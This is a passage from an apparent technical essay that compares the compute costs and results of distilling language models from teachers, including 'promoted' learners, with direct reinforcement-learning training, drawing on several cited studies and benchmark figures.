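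Busbridge and colleagues trained pupils and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to predict ordinary text. For a developer who wants one pupil and has no teacher, training the pupil directly gives a better model than using the same computation to train a teacher first. Distillation can be more efficient if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to an amount of computation that grows with the pupil's size. A promoted learner already exists, which favours promotion. However, the experiments cover pretraining and may not carry over to later stages.

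Ma's programming experiment, in which an improved descendant of the starting model taught better than stronger models did, has the most complete compute figures for a later stage. Producing the descendant by reinforcement learning took about 747 million training tokens and 1,243 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Using it to teach a fresh copy of the starting model took 35.3 million tokens and about 57 GPU-hours, including the teacher's scoring. That copy scored 14.03. Direct reinforcement learning scored 10.17 after about 41.7 million tokens and only 13.49 after 480 million.

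Distillation is clearly the better use of a small compute budget if a teacher is already available. Including the teacher's training, the pupil took about 1,300 GPU-hours and scored slightly less than the teacher, which had reached 14.65 after 1,243. Training two pupils this way would take about 1,357 GPU-hours, compared with 2,486 to train both separately by reinforcement learning. But if the pupils are identical to the model the teacher was trained from, the developer can copy the teacher's weights using almost no compute. Distillation can therefore offer a real saving only for pupils that differ from that model, and the two such pupils in Ma's experiments didn't improve.

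*Train Ahead, Distill Back* gives a reason to promote a learner even when the pupil is an earlier copy of itself. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 50 updates and then taught its own earlier version. The restarted pupil began behind a model that had simply kept training, but it reached a higher peak score on the AIME 2025 competition, even counting the teacher's 50 updates. The comparison covers one model and counts updates instead of computation, and the new teacher also had to write example solutions. The researchers limited that extra work by using the improved teacher for only part of the training. A 4-billion-parameter pupil averaged 41.3% on three competitions when it used the improved teacher for the first 25 updates, 28.0% when it did so for updates 50 to 75, and 27.5% without it.

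Replacing a teacher of similar size to the pupil saves little computation. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) notes that ordinary reinforcement learning already runs a second model over every answer to keep the pupil from changing too much. Using a slightly larger teacher as that second model adds little computation, and the pupil can save more than that by learning to write shorter answers. Having the teacher score only some answers doesn't save much either. In *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026), the teacher scores only incorrect answers, so it scores fewer as the pupil improves. But it has to process each one twice, and in one set-up the method needed only 7.1% fewer operations than plain on-policy distillation.

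The saving can be larger when the expert is a commercial model billed by the token. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert for a 32-billion-parameter pupil that repairs software. For a 7-billion-parameter pupil, the researchers chose an open 32-billion-parameter model as the expert "for cheaper experimentation". That model had learned from Claude's demonstrations, so a learner did take over as the teacher, although it had not outperformed its expert. Its pupil solved 20.8% of the problems in a standard test, compared with 15.2% for a similar model trained only on Claude's demonstrations. The pupil also trained on more examples, and the researchers didn't try Claude as its teacher, so the result doesn't show how much quality they gave up for the lower price.

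Promotion can also save running costs by combining several specialists in one model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that learned from specialist teachers through on-policy distillation. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above the best teacher's 93.9%. On a test of web research, its score rose from 42.5% to 45.4%, well below the specialist's 51.7%. A developer who needed the specialist's level of performance in web research would have to keep running the specialist, which would reduce the saving.
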